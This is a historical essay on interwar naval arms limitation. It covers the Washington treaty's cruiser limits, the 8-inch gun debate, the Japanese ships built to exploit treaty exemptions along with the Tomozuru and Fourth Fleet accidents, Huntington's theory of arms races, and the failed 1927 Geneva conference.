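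The 8-inch gun was less certainly superior than this reasoning assumed. Crews could load 6-inch shells by hand but needed machinery for 8-inch shells, which slowed the larger gun's fire. A 1931 essay from the U.S. Naval Institute estimated that a 6-inch cruiser could fire two to three times as many shots a minute from the same number of guns. With Fanning's shell weights, each 6-inch gun would fire 200 to 300 pounds of shell in the time an 8-inch gun fired 250 pounds. The essay argued that the 6-inch ship would do more damage at ranges where its shells could pierce the enemy's armour. In 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, who had championed the 8-inch cruiser, valued the 6-inch gun at 0.96 of the 8-inch gun, according to Braisted.

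The larger gun therefore had a clear advantage only at long range, in good visibility and on a ship fast enough to keep its distance. Fanning suspects that the General Board preferred it partly because it was larger. But no navy could find out which gun was better without a war, and a navy that wrongly trusted the 6-inch gun would lose ships. Enough admirals believed in the 8-inch gun that the others had to match it.

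Jellicoe thought the limit on each cruiser was too high. The New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Question* (1927) reports that at a Royal Academy banquet that April he called fixing the size of cruisers at 10,000 tons the greatest mistake of the Washington conference. He said it had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and forced a standard of 10,000 tons on all future ones. He was arguing for a British policy, since smaller ships would have made the seventy cruisers he wanted easier to afford. "Obsolete" was also too strong for ships that could still escort convoys or fight other 6-inch cruisers.

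Britain's own shipbuilding supports him on the new standard. The government told Parliament in July 1930 that the British Empire had laid down no cruisers designed for guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918 (Hansard, 1930), although Britain wanted small cruisers more than any other large navy did. Over the same period Japan had laid down thirteen, the United States eight, and France and Italy four each. The American ships all belonged to the *Omaha* class, which dated from before the treaty.

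### The count of 8-inch cruisers

In 1923, soon after the treaty, the British naval staff recommended seventeen cruisers of 10,000 tons. Japan began a class of four. The U.S. Navy's General Board pointed to the foreign ships and asked for sixteen, with work on eight to start in the next budget year.

Politicians reduced or delayed some of these plans. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, presented new cruisers partly as work for the unemployed, and the Labour government that followed cut an order from eight cruisers to five. After Baldwin returned to office, his finance minister, Winston Churchill, opposed building more because he saw no threat in the Far East that required them, but Baldwin mostly sided with the navy. Japan's finance minister cut fifty million yen from the navy's estimates for 1925, none of it from the cruisers. The US Congress authorised eight cruisers in 1924 but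 provided no money to build them.

The table counts modern cruisers with 8-inch guns, including ships that governments had planned but not yet begun. It leaves out armoured cruisers from before the war.

| Country | 1922, when the treaty was signed | 1927 | 1930, before the London agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 0 | 13 building | 18 built, building or planned |
| United States | 0 | 8 authorised, 2 of them begun | 23 built, building or planned |
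| Japan | 0 | 8 building or planned | 12 built or building |
| France | 0 | 3 | 7 by 1937 |
| Italy | 0 | 2 | 7 by 1937 |

Contemporary counts differ because they treat unfinished and colonial ships differently. The 1927 figures for the three largest navies come from Braisted, and those for France and Italy from TIME, which gave Britain fourteen and Japan only four. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament in November 1927 that eleven 10,000-ton cruisers were being built for the Royal Navy (Hansard, 1927). Braisted's count of thirteen also includes two for Australia. Another answer that day listed all eight American ships as under construction, although the United States had laid down only two by the summer (Hansard, 1927).

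The British figure for 1930 is the fifteen ships listed in Hansard (1937) plus three planned ships that the government then gave up. The French and Italian figures come from the same 1937 list. Japan's twelve include four ships of little more than 7,000 tons, planned before the treaty. These four show that a navy could put 8-inch guns on a ship well below the weight limit, though Japan's next eight were all full-size.

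The United States had the largest increase between 1927 and 1930, from eight authorised ships to twenty-three, most of them added after the Geneva talks failed. A February 1930 comparison in *Naval Armaments* put British cruisers built, building and planned at 363,931 tons and American ones at 326,001. Britain had 231,130 more tons in completed ships, but American ships under construction and on order almost closed the gap.

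A 10,000-ton cruiser cost Britain about £2.14 million to build and £215,000 a year to keep in full commission, according to Hansard's *Naval Armaments Conference*. At that price the thirteen ships of 1927 cost nearly £28 million, almost as much as three of the giant capital ships Britain had given up in 1922. Keeping one in full commission for twenty years would cost twice as much as building it.

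### What *Pensacola* and the County class gave up

Designers could not fit everything the admirals wanted into 10,000 tons. In 1921 the British naval staff asked for a ship of that weight with 7.5-inch or 8-inch guns, a speed of 33 knots and enough fuel for 5,500 nautical miles. The navy's constructors replied that an enlarged *Hawkins* would need about 11,000 tons to reach 31 knots, 12,000 to carry the fuel as well and 12,500 to reach 33 knots. The American General Board wanted 8-inch guns, a speed of 35 knots and a range of 10,000 miles. Its engineers had drawn ships of 8,250 to 12,000 tons.

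*Pensacola*, the first American treaty cruiser, carried ten 8-inch guns and could make 32 knots, three knots slower than the Board had wanted. Its designers gave up armour to fit that many guns, and the next American class carried nine. In 1921 the Board had asked for a bridge protected against shell splinters and a belt of armour beside the machinery, with little elsewhere, on the theory that firepower would make up for weak protection. The designers were also so careful about weight that the finished ship was about 900 tons under the limit, a margin they could have used for armour.

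Britain's County class cruisers carried eight 8-inch guns and could reach about 31 knots. They had long range and could stay at sea for long periods, but their sides had almost no armour. In February 1926 the Controller of the Navy, who oversaw shipbuilding, complained that the first two groups, the *Kent* and *London* classes, had too much weight in guns and too little protection, especially around the ammunition magazines. He suggested 7-inch or 7.5-inch guns for later ships.

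The 8-inch guns also caused trouble. Fanning describes an October 1926 report by the navy's director of ordnance, which found that they could not keep up a high shell velocity for more than a few rounds. A larger powder charge might have required new guns and mountings and left less room in the magazines. Designers had also failed to speed up loading. The director of gunnery development recommended either a new gun or a larger number of smaller ones, and halfheartedly suggested giving up the 8-inch gun. But nobody could finish a new design in time for the ships planned for 1926 and 1927, so Britain kept ordering the existing gun.

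Jellicoe and the General Board had drawn opposite lessons from Jutland. In his memoir *The Grand Fleet*, Jellicoe argued that weakly protected ships, even with better guns, were no match for well-protected ones. *Hybrid Cruisers* reports that London's *Daily Telegraph* applied the same lesson to the County class in March 1931. The newspaper called the class a hybrid "born of political expediency", with the faults of the early battlecruisers, three of which had blown up at Jutland, and said the British navy would build no more of them.

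The U.S. Naval Institute's essay of the same year was almost as harsh about treaty cruisers in general. It described them as too slow to catch a 33-knot light cruiser and too weak to survive near battleships. They had no advantage as scouts, and their slow fire made them worse than ships with 6-inch guns at stopping torpedo attacks. They were good for destroying smaller cruisers that attacked trade and for catching most aircraft carriers.

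The essay nevertheless called the treaty cruiser a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without". It argued that wartime experience gave European navies no reason to build such ships, and that governments wanted them because they were the most powerful allowed and because others had them. It also predicted that they would make navies spend more on other ships, such as faster destroyers and better-armed carriers. Its forecast that two 16,000-ton ships would replace each large battleship proved wrong within a few years, when navies began building 35,000-ton battleships again. The essay did credit the treaty cruiser with one benefit, which was that tonnage used for it could not go into ships better suited to attacking trade.

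### Whether the treaty caused the cruiser race

Cruisers were already getting larger before the conference met. Besides the *Hawkins* class and the American plans, Friedman cites a wartime German design for a 12,000-ton cruiser to serve overseas, which the Kaiser wanted enlarged to 14,000 tons. The French Admiral Grasset argued that France should build 10,000-ton cruisers with 7-inch or 8-inch guns, because the peace settlement limited new German ships to that weight. Friedman concludes that cruisers were clearly "tending towards 10,000 tons". Navies also had old ships to replace, and the United States had commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923. On this view, the conference set the limit at a size that navies would have reached anyway.

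Most of those large cruisers were still only plans, however, and no parliament was obliged to fund them. France had ordered none of Grasset's ships, and the American government had declined to pay for its navy's. Japan's newest planned cruisers were far below 10,000 tons, and Dreyer was trying to hold Britain to 7,500 tons. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's essay, France, Italy and several smaller navies were then building fast cruisers with 6-inch guns.

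The best evidence that the treaty mattered is that five navies with different needs all adopted cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. American cruisers had to cross the Pacific with few bases on the way, Italy's worked mainly in the Mediterranean, and Japan had bases throughout the western Pacific. Their needs alone would hardly have led them all to the same design. Rivalry might have pushed them towards larger ships even without the treaty, but the treaty let each navy predict what size the others were likely to choose. It also gave American admirals a standard to put before Congress, which had refused them five large cruisers in 1921 and authorised eight in 1924. Fanning notes that worsening relations with Japan and reports of foreign building also helped change votes.

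Without any limit on size, the race would probably have produced larger ships. In 1921, along with its 10,000-ton cruiser, the British naval staff asked about a 15,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns, which the constructors thought would come out nearer 19,000 tons. Friedman reports that five ships of about that size would have cost as much as eight of the *Hawkins* class, so the British and American governments, which were cutting back even on smaller programmes, might have bought fewer.

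The battleship limits also depended on some upper limit for cruisers. Without one, a navy that had used up its capital-ship total could have built 19,000-ton ships with 10-inch guns and called them cruisers. The 10,000-ton line prevented this, but the maximum size for cruisers could have been set below that line. The conference could have counted everything above 10,000 tons as a capital ship and still limited cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns.

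Jellicoe's lower limit would have left Britain's existing cruisers useful for longer, since no new ship could have outranged them. The treaty could have made an exception for the *Hawkins* class, as it did for *Hood* among the battleships. The United States would have been harder to satisfy, because its officers already thought the 7,050-ton *Omaha* class had too little range for the Pacific. The treaty did not count fuel as part of a ship's weight, but it did count the larger hull needed to carry more of it. The conference was unlikely to agree to a limit that allowed only cruisers the American navy considered useless in its most probable war.

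Britain was also less committed to small cruisers in 1921 than it later claimed. *Smaller Cruisers*, a 1936 newspaper report, says the Admiralty had always considered 10,000 tons excessive, but Friedman describes the staff's requests for 10,000-ton and 15,000-ton ships. The Admiralty began to argue strongly for small cruisers once other navies could match its large ones.

In the 1930s Britain built smaller cruisers in the hope that other countries would do the same. According to TIME's *The Commons*, the minister in charge of the navy then told Parliament that Britain would return to larger ones because the United States and Japan had not followed. Getting them to build smaller cruisers would have taken a binding limit, since Britain's example had not persuaded them.

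Even a binding limit of that kind would have reduced the size of cruisers more surely than their number. The 1936 report estimated that building cruisers of 8,000 tons with 6-inch guns, instead of 10,000 tons, might save Britain £300,000 a ship. If that saving had applied in 1927, the money for Britain's thirteen large cruisers would have bought about fifteen smaller ones. Britain might have saved the money or built the extra ships, since it was still far short of seventy modern cruisers.

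The treaty therefore probably did not start the growth of cruisers, but it led every major navy to buy a size that a few admirals had wanted. It also kept cruisers from growing further. The three largest navies did not agree to limit the number of 8-inch cruisers until 1930, when Britain gave up three planned ships and the United States gave up five.

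## Competition in unlimited ship types and in power per ton

Cruisers were the largest ships that the 1922 treaty left without a limit on total tonnage, but navies also competed by building destroyers, scouts and submarines of unusual size. They designed ships that fell just outside a limited category and worked to get more guns, speed and armour out of each ton. All of this was legal as long as the ships kept within the weight limits.

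### Bigger scouts, destroyers and submarines

Destroyers were fast, unarmoured ships that attacked larger ships with torpedoes and protected their own fleet from submarines. In the early 1920s they usually weighed between 1,000 and 1,300 tons, far below the treaty's limit on single ships.

In 1922 France ordered six ships of about 2,100 tons to scout for its fleet, when its ordinary destroyers weighed about 1,300 tons. The scouts it built in the early 1930s reached nearly 2,600 tons and carried five 5.5-inch guns, and one ship exceeded 45 knots on trial. Italy, their most likely opponent, responded with cruisers of about 5,000 tons, armed with 6-inch guns and meant to be fast enough to hunt them.

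The 1931 essay from the U.S. Naval Institute described this as a general pattern, in which each new type of warship forces other navies to build a "countertype". It predicted that navies would respond to the treaty cruiser with destroyers of about 1,800 tons and 40 knots, because a 10,000-ton ship was a worthwhile target for a torpedo. By 1936 the United States and Britain were both building destroyers of about 1,850 tons, close to the predicted size, but none could reach 40 knots.

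Japan had already fitted more weapons per ton in its Special Type destroyers, the first of which entered service in 1928. Each weighed about 1,700 tons and carried six 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes, while ships of the previous class weighed about 1,300 tons and carried four 4.7-inch guns and six tubes. Weight rose by about 30 percent, and the number of guns and tubes by half. Japan built twenty-four Special Type ships, which together weighed more than a full-size battleship, and none of that weight counted against the Washington Treaty's limits on total tonnage.

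Japan wanted ships of the types that had no total tonnage cap because the treaty limited its battleship tonnage to 60 percent of America's. Its admirals planned to wear down the American fleet with submarines and night torpedo attacks as it crossed the Pacific, so that the battleships would meet on more equal terms. The historian Sadao Asada, quoted by Costlow, says the Japanese navy also meant its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

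Submarines grew for similar reasons. Japan built boats of about 2,000 tons that could cross the Pacific and return without refuelling, to watch the American fleet from the day it left port. France built *Surcouf*, a submarine of 2,880 tons with two 8-inch guns, the largest guns the 1922 treaty allowed it to carry. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which the five powers signed in London in 1930, limited most new submarines to 2,000 tons but made a special exception for *Surcouf*.

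The United States mostly stayed out of this competition. It had more than two hundred destroyers left over from the war and began no new ones between 1922 and 1932. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. He blames this gap on the lack of a total cap on cruisers, and notes that American strength relative to Japan held up much better in the categories that had one.

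Hoffman also argues that the pause in battleship building pushed money towards aircraft carriers. American admirals asked for carriers throughout the 1920s but ranked them last among their requests and battleship modernisation first. Nobody at Washington had planned this diversion, but it helped the navies that made it, because carriers proved more useful than battleships in the Second World War.

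### Ships designed to miss a category

A navy could also build a type of ship the treaty limited but keep it just outside the treaty's definition. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built exclusively to carry aircraft. Japan's two large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, used 53,800 tons of its 81,000-ton carrier limit, which left room for one more full-size ship. A carrier of less than 10,000 tons would not count toward the limit.

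Japan planned *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons and laid its keel in November 1929. The next year, the London conference extended the tonnage limits to carriers of any displacement. By then the Japanese navy had also decided that the planned 24 aircraft were too few for a useful ship, so it doubled the number and put a second hangar on top of the first. *Ryujo* therefore had a tall superstructure on a narrow, light hull designed to fit under the old exemption threshold.

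The 1930 treaty allowed a different hybrid, a cruiser with a landing deck. Such a ship still counted as a cruiser unless it was designed exclusively as a carrier, and a navy could use up to a quarter of its total cruiser tonnage for these ships. The Naval Institute's essay described an American plan for one with eight 6-inch guns and a flight deck. According to the essay, it would be superior to a cruiser with 8-inch guns in good flying weather, but its light protection and exposed deck would put it at a disadvantage in bad weather. The United States never built such a ship.

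Japan made more use of another exemption, for support ships. Under the 1930 treaty, a support ship did not count towards any total if it had no armour or torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, a designed speed of 20 knots or less, and no equipment for landing aircraft. A tender, which carries supplies and workshops for submarines or seaplanes, could meet these conditions and still have a long, strong hull suitable for a flight deck. Japan launched the submarine tender *Taigei* in 1933 and designed four more tenders with conversion in mind. It turned all five into aircraft carriers between 1940 and 1944.

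The exemption depended on how a ship was fitted out, not on what a shipyard could convert it into in a year. A ban on preparing tenders for conversion, like the 1922 rule for merchant ships, would have been hard to apply. Any large hull can be converted into a carrier, though a poor one, so an inspector would have had to judge whether a roomy deck or a strong frame was meant for repairing submarines or for landing aircraft.

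Germany exploited a gap between two treaties when it built the *Deutschland*, the first pocket battleship. The peace settlement of 1919 capped the ship's weight but did not limit the calibre of its guns, and the Washington limits on calibre did not bind Germany. Each of its six 11-inch guns fired a shell of about 660 pounds, so one salvo weighed almost 4,000 pounds, twice as much as a salvo from a British treaty cruiser with eight 8-inch guns.

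*Deutschland* was also faster than nearly all battleships, so few ships could both catch it and beat it. The Naval Institute's essay counted seven battlecruisers in the world and about ten times as many treaty cruisers. Besides battlecruisers, it named *Deutschland* as possibly the only type of ship suited to countering the treaty cruiser. Germany offered to stop work on the ship if the Washington powers let Germany join their treaty with a battleship allowance of 125,000 tons. France refused, because accepting would have meant revising the peace settlement. A Washington signatory could have built the same ship only by counting it against its capital-ship total, and none did.

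### More fighting power from the same weight

When a treaty fixes a ship's weight, a designer who wants thicker armour has to save weight on the hull, the engines or the guns. Navies therefore spent the 1920s and 1930s looking for ways to make each of these lighter.

The hull was the largest item. Shipbuilders had traditionally riveted overlapping steel plates, which doubled the thickness of metal at every joint. Welding joined the plates edge to edge. German builders welded most of *Deutschland*'s hull, which reduced its weight by about 15 percent. The same saving on a cruiser with a 4,000-ton hull structure would free 600 tons. Side armour 300 feet long and 12 feet high weighs about 130 tons per inch of thickness, counting both sides of the ship, so 600 tons would be enough for more than four inches.

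Engineers also raised the pressure and temperature of the steam. Each pound of steam then did more work, so smaller boilers and turbines could produce the same power. American destroyers of 1918 used steam at about 265 pounds per square inch, and those of the late 1930s used it at about 600. The newer engines also burned less fuel, which allowed a smaller hull.

Grouping the guns also saved armour, because three guns in one turret need less of it than three in separate turrets. Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney* had all nine of their 16-inch guns in three turrets ahead of the bridge, close enough together for a short belt of armour to protect their ammunition. *Hood* was at least 6,000 tons heavier and carried eight 15-inch guns. The newer ships had stronger armament and much better protection, but much of this apparent gain came from using less powerful engines, which limited them to 23 knots,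 about eight fewer than *Hood*.

Early and late treaty cruisers allow a closer comparison.

| Cruiser | Entered service | Standard displacement (tons) | 8-inch guns | Speed (knots) | Side armour at the machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 1930 | 9,100 | 10 | 32 | 2.5 inches |
| *New Orleans* (United States) | 1934 | 9,950 | 9 | 33 | 5 inches |
| *Tourville* (France) | 1928 | 10,000 | 8 | 34 | none |
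| *Algérie* (France) | 1934 | 10,000 | 8 | 31 | 4.3 inches |

American designers doubled the side armour within four years and gave up one gun. They also used 850 tons that *Pensacola* had left unused. The extra belt armour would have needed only about 320 of those tons, so better engineering may explain less of the improvement than it first appears. The French designers had no spare tonnage, so they offset the weight of *Algérie*'s armour partly by giving up three knots of speed and partly by using lighter construction.

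Asada rated Japan's heavy cruisers the best of the period, faster, more heavily armed and longer-ranged than the American ones. Some of that advantage came from extra weight that Japan did not declare. Hoffman puts the excess at up to 3,000 tons per ship.

### *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Japan pushed its designs furthest, and two accidents in eighteen months showed that it had gone too far.

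The London treaty was the first to cap Japan's total destroyer tonnage, but it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in Japan's Failure Knowledge Database of engineering accidents, explains that the navy had wanted some 1,000-ton destroyers but lacked the tonnage, so it ordered torpedo boats small enough to be exempt. Each was to carry three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes at 30 knots. That was half the guns and nearly half the tubes of a Special Type destroyer, on about a third of the weight.

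The builders used welding and light alloys and trimmed the engines. But the guns came in the same kind of turret that destroyers used, and each department of naval headquarters added elaborate equipment. Most of this sat high in the ship. After launching the first boat, *Chidori*, in April 1933, the shipyard found that the boat was 30 tons too heavy and that its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher than planned.

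A ship with a high centre of gravity is slower to right itself when it leans, and past a certain angle it rolls over. During a trial, *Chidori* leaned more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew called off the sharper turn as too dangerous. After the navy added bulges to the sides of the hull, *Chidori* made the sharp turn with a lean of 20 degrees, completed a two-day trial in strong wind, and joined the fleet.

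*Tomozuru*, the third boat, entered service on 24 February 1934. On 12 March it left Sasebo with two other ships for a night exercise, but rising seas forced them to turn back. Waves struck the boat from behind at an angle, in time with its natural roll. Its signal lamp went dark at 4:12 a.m. Searchers found it upside down that afternoon and towed it into port with survivors still inside. A hundred men died and sixteen survived.

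The boat had been carrying a full load of torpedoes high up and little of the fuel and water that would have added weight low in the hull. Three weeks later, Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo's inquiry reported that the boat had lacked stability. The navy planned changes separately for every ship in the fleet, made them during 1934 and 1935, and reconsidered the designs of all ships then under construction. The surviving boats of the class, and *Tomozuru* after repairs, received lighter guns and lost half their torpedo tubes. Japan finished only four of the twenty boats it had planned for the class.

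Eighteen months later, on 26 September 1935, a typhoon exposed a different weakness when it caught the Fourth Fleet on manoeuvres about 250 miles east of Japan. The waves broke the bows off two Special Type destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*. They also crushed walls around *Ryujo*'s bridge, put the older carrier *Hosho* out of control and loosened rivets in the heavy cruiser *Myoko*. The tender *Taigei* leaned more than 50 degrees and took in water. Kobayashi reports in *The 4th Fleet incident* that every ship in the storm suffered some damage.

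Naval designers everywhere calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high. The crew of the cruiser *Nachi* measured waves that day that were 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, a ratio of about ten. When a steep wave lifts both ends of a ship, the middle sags and the deck plates press together. Investigators calculated that in waves of this shape the stress on a Special Type destroyer was 45 percent higher amidships than the standard calculation allowed, and 69 percent higher towards the bow. To save weight, the designers had used thinner strengthening at the bow and stern, and later additions had made the ships heavier than planned. The deck plates wrinkled and then cracked, and the bows broke off.

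In July an officer had examined wrinkled plates on another ship of the class, *Murakumo*, and concluded that the hull was seriously weak. He recommended that the navy reconsider sending the class on the manoeuvres. But his superior feared public embarrassment, so the navy strengthened *Murakumo* and sent the others to sea.

A second committee worked for five months and reported in April 1936. Yards stripped the plating and decks from most of the small ships, removed their bridges and rebuilt the structure underneath. They went back to riveting the parts that gave a hull its strength, although the committee did not consider welding the direct cause. The work lasted until the end of 1938. Japan kept the findings secret. Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) reported that four destroyers had collided with an aircraft carrier and that 54 men had been swept overboard and had probably drowned.

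Kobayashi blames the naval treaties in part for both accidents, because they led the navy to demand more fighting power from each ship. This is convincing for *Tomozuru*, which existed only because of the 600-ton exemption. It is less convincing for the Special Type destroyers, which Japan designed when their total tonnage had no limit and their unit cap was 10,000 tons. Japan could have added several hundred tons of steel to each without breaking any rule, but limited money and the navy's own preference for guns and speed kept their weight down.

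American ships had the same problem. In December 1944 a typhoon off the Philippines capsized three American destroyers and killed more than 700 men. The destroyers' fuel tanks were nearly empty, as *Tomozuru*'s had been, and the American navy knew nothing of the Japanese findings.

### Huntington's two kinds of arms race

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Arms Races* (1958) that the form of an arms race affects whether it ends in war. He called a race quantitative when each side adds more of the weapons it already has, and qualitative when each side replaces its weapons with new and better ones. Most races contain some of both. He thought the quantitative kind was more dangerous, for two reasons.

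Huntington concludes that qualitative races push the two sides towards equality. Every new weapon starts the contest again, so a country that has fallen behind gets another chance, and rivals tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. In a quantitative race, the side with more money and determination will eventually win, so the side about to lose has a reason to fight while it still can.

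The other reason is the burden at home, where more ships and soldiers take a growing share of a country's wealth and governments win support for the sacrifice by stirring up hostility to the rival. Money for new weapons mostly comes from spending on old ones. Huntington points out that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million to £32.2 million in the five years around the introduction of *Dreadnought*.

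He also concluded that an agreement limiting numbers makes war less likely because it pushes competition into quality, while an agreement limiting quality makes war more likely because it pushes competition into numbers. By that reasoning, he would have kept the naval treaties' cap on total tonnage and been wary of their limits on single ships.

The cruiser race supports part of Huntington's warning. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total tonnage, and countries competed by building more of them. For battleships, the limit on total tonnage prevented this, so his warning hardly applies to them.

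The cruiser race did not end in war, either. Huntington lists an Anglo-American naval race from 1916 to 1930 that ended in the London treaty, and says elsewhere in the essay that war is least likely when two countries have few grievances against each other. He also notes that two countries race only when each sets its target by the other's fleet, and that Britain set an absolute target for cruisers, based on its empire's needs. Britain kept asking for seventy cruisers whatever the Americans built, though Huntington suspected that such absolute targets often hid a wish for superiority.

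His claim about equality holds up less well, because some qualitative leads lasted long enough to matter. The Special Type entered service in 1928, and the United States and Britain did not complete destroyers with comparable guns until 1936 and 1938 respectively. Japan also developed a torpedo fuelled with pure oxygen that ran more than three times as far as its American counterpart at about the same speed. The United States did not understand the torpedo's capabilities until 1943. Hoffman credits Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, not to the extra size of its cruisers.

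When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors labelled each of the thirteen races on his list as quantitative, qualitative or mixed. Four of the six finished races labelled purely quantitative ended in war, compared with one of the six that had a qualitative element. This is only tentative evidence that quantitative races are more likely to end in war, because the numbers are small and depend on the labels. The editors called the American–Japanese race of 1934 to 1941 quantitative, even though Japan began building the giant *Yamato* during it. Relabelling that race as mixed changes the figures to three of five quantitative races and two of seven with a qualitative element. The list also treats the Anglo-German naval race as having faded out in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war.

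The race between the United States and Japan is the most important case for the naval treaties. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, dates it from the failure of the 1936 London conference to Pearl Harbor. The relative size of the two fleets clearly influenced when Japan attacked. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70 percent. A September 1941 Japanese government paper, quoted by Costlow, warned that American naval strength would surpass Japan's after the next autumn and that Japan would then have to surrender "without a fight". Huntington himself describes the attack on Pearl Harbor as partly preventive.

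Neither kind of race explains why Japan and the United States were enemies. Japan was fighting in China, and the United States had cut off its oil. Huntington writes that the balance of 1922 broke down because the men who took control of Japan in the early 1930s would not accept it, not because of the inferior ratio alone. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control that deals only with technical limits. The Washington treaty was part of a wider settlement in the Pacific, and once Japan rejected that settlement, tonnage limits of any design had little political basis.

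A historian whom Costlow quotes goes further, arguing that American restraint in shipbuilding may have tempted Japan into an unrestricted race. This fits another argument in Huntington's essay better than it fits his distinction between quantity and quality. He thought war became more likely when a challenged country failed to respond at first and then rushed to catch up, because the rival would see its own lead shrinking. The United States built slowly for most of the treaty period, and its large expansion in 1940 left Japan about two years in which it could still hope to win.

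## Adding total limits in 1930 and dropping them in 1936

After the Washington treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan tried at Geneva in 1927 to agree on caps on total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but failed. They succeeded at London in 1930. When the treaties came up for renewal at London in 1935, Japan walked out, and the remaining powers dropped all the caps on total tonnage and kept only limits on single ships.

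### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to negotiate about the types of ship whose total tonnage their treaty had not limited. France and Italy declined, and the United States, Britain and Japan met on 20 June 1927. The American delegates proposed total limits of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Within its total, each navy could build any cruiser the Washington treaty allowed. Britain wanted to divide cruisers into two classes. It would accept a fixed number of 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, in the ratio 5:5:3. Other new cruisers could not exceed 7,500 tons or carry guns above 6 inches, but each navy could build as many of them as it wanted.

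According to *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014), the British naval staff had worked out in April how many cruisers Britain needed. It allowed five cruisers for every three capital ships, which gave Britain twenty-five to accompany the battle fleet. It then added forty-five to protect trade, based on the length of the sea routes and the traffic on them. The same method gave the United States forty-seven cruisers in all and Japan twenty-one. Britain's seventy would weigh about 600,000 tons, twice the highest American figure. To fit them into 300,000 tons, Britain would have had to build ships averaging less than 4,300 tons.

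A limit on the size of each cruiser would have done Britain little harm. It had naval bases along most of its trade routes, so its cruisers could refuel often and did not need large hulls. Its forty-eight completed cruisers averaged just under 5,000 tons, and they would stay useful for longer if other navies stopped building large ones. A low limit on total tonnage would have hurt Britain, because it already had about 380,000 tons of cruisers built or under construction.

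The United States was in the opposite position, because it had few overseas bases. Frank Kellogg, the secretary of state, told the British ambassador that American naval authorities thought cruisers with 6-inch guns would be of little use for protecting merchant ships far from a base. But a low total would have suited the Americans. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) points out that about 250,000 tons matched the number of cruisers the United States planned to build anyway.

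The British also objected on principle to limiting only total tonnage. In the delegates' closing statement, printed in U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 1 to September 1* (1927), they said the largest ship and heaviest gun allowed "must inevitably become the standard". Under a total limit, a navy that builds larger ships can have fewer of them, but that would not have kept foreign 8-inch cruisers off the trade routes. Britain could have kept its numbers only by accepting that many of its ships would lose to those cruisers.

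The negotiators changed their positions a lot in a month. The table shows the main proposals, with the tonnage for each of Britain and the United States.

| Proposal | Total | Cruisers with 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns | Limit on other new cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June | 250,000–300,000 tons of cruisers | As many as fit | None below the Washington limits |
| Britain, June | None for smaller cruisers | Equal numbers, with Britain asking for 15 | 7,500 tons, 6-inch guns |
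| United States, 5 July | 400,000 tons of cruisers | 25 | 8-inch guns allowed |
| Junior delegates, 12 July | 550,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers | 12 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |
| Britain and Japan, 17 July | 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers | 12 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |

The July proposals by the junior delegates and by Britain and Japan also let each navy keep some old ships on top of its total. William Bridgeman, who led the British delegation, calculated that the junior delegates' plan would give Britain twelve large cruisers and sixty small ones. The Japanese thought the plan's total was too high, and the Americans would not accept its limits on guns and size. That month, Time's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the British and Americans could agree on 450,000 tons of cruisers but not on how to divide the tonnage among ships of different sizes. The disagreement over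 the total had therefore narrowed, but the limit on single ships was still in dispute.

The British cabinet was divided over the larger question of whether to grant the United States equality in small cruisers at all. Winston Churchill argued that equality between a country "whose navy is its life" and one that wanted a navy for prestige would really mean superiority for the second. British cruisers had to spread over the world's trade routes, while the Americans could gather theirs at one point. The Admiralty said its need for forty-five trade cruisers was absolute and did not depend on other navies. Yet ministers heard in July that if the United States built seventy cruisers, Japan would ask for fifty, and Britain would then need more than seventy. Austen Chamberlain, now foreign secretary, called this a vicious circle.

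On 26 July ten ministers voted to insist on 6-inch guns for the smaller cruisers until 1936. Six others, including Bridgeman, would have let the delegates accept 8-inch guns until 1931 if nothing else could save the talks. Kellogg said the United States would never limit one class of cruiser and leave another unlimited. The conference closed on 4 August, and Bridgeman's fellow delegate Lord Cecil resigned from the government in protest.

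Poor preparation made all this worse. The Admiralty had kept its plan secret to surprise the Americans. They had come expecting Britain to accept the Washington ratio for every type of ship, and learned of the claim to seventy cruisers only after the conference had opened.

### France's single total

France had refused to attend partly because it objected to limiting ships by category. Its reply, translated in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*, shows that it still wanted what it had backed at the League talks, a single limit on total tonnage, which each country could divide among ship types as it chose. It also refused to settle naval limits before limits on armies and air forces. France argued that five powers could make rules for battleships among themselves because almost no other country had any, but that every navy had light vessels and so should take part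 in limiting them.

A single total suited France, which had a modest budget and two coasts to defend. It could put its tonnage into submarines and fast light ships one year and into battleships another, depending on whether Italy or Germany worried it more. In April 1927 Cecil objected that the French plan left countries largely free to compete in the size and gun power of ships, according to a report in Papers Past. *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (Manawatu Times, 1927) reports that a Swedish delegate suggested combining the two systems. Every country would accept an overall total, the great powers would also accept totals by category, and everyone would publish building programmes in advance.

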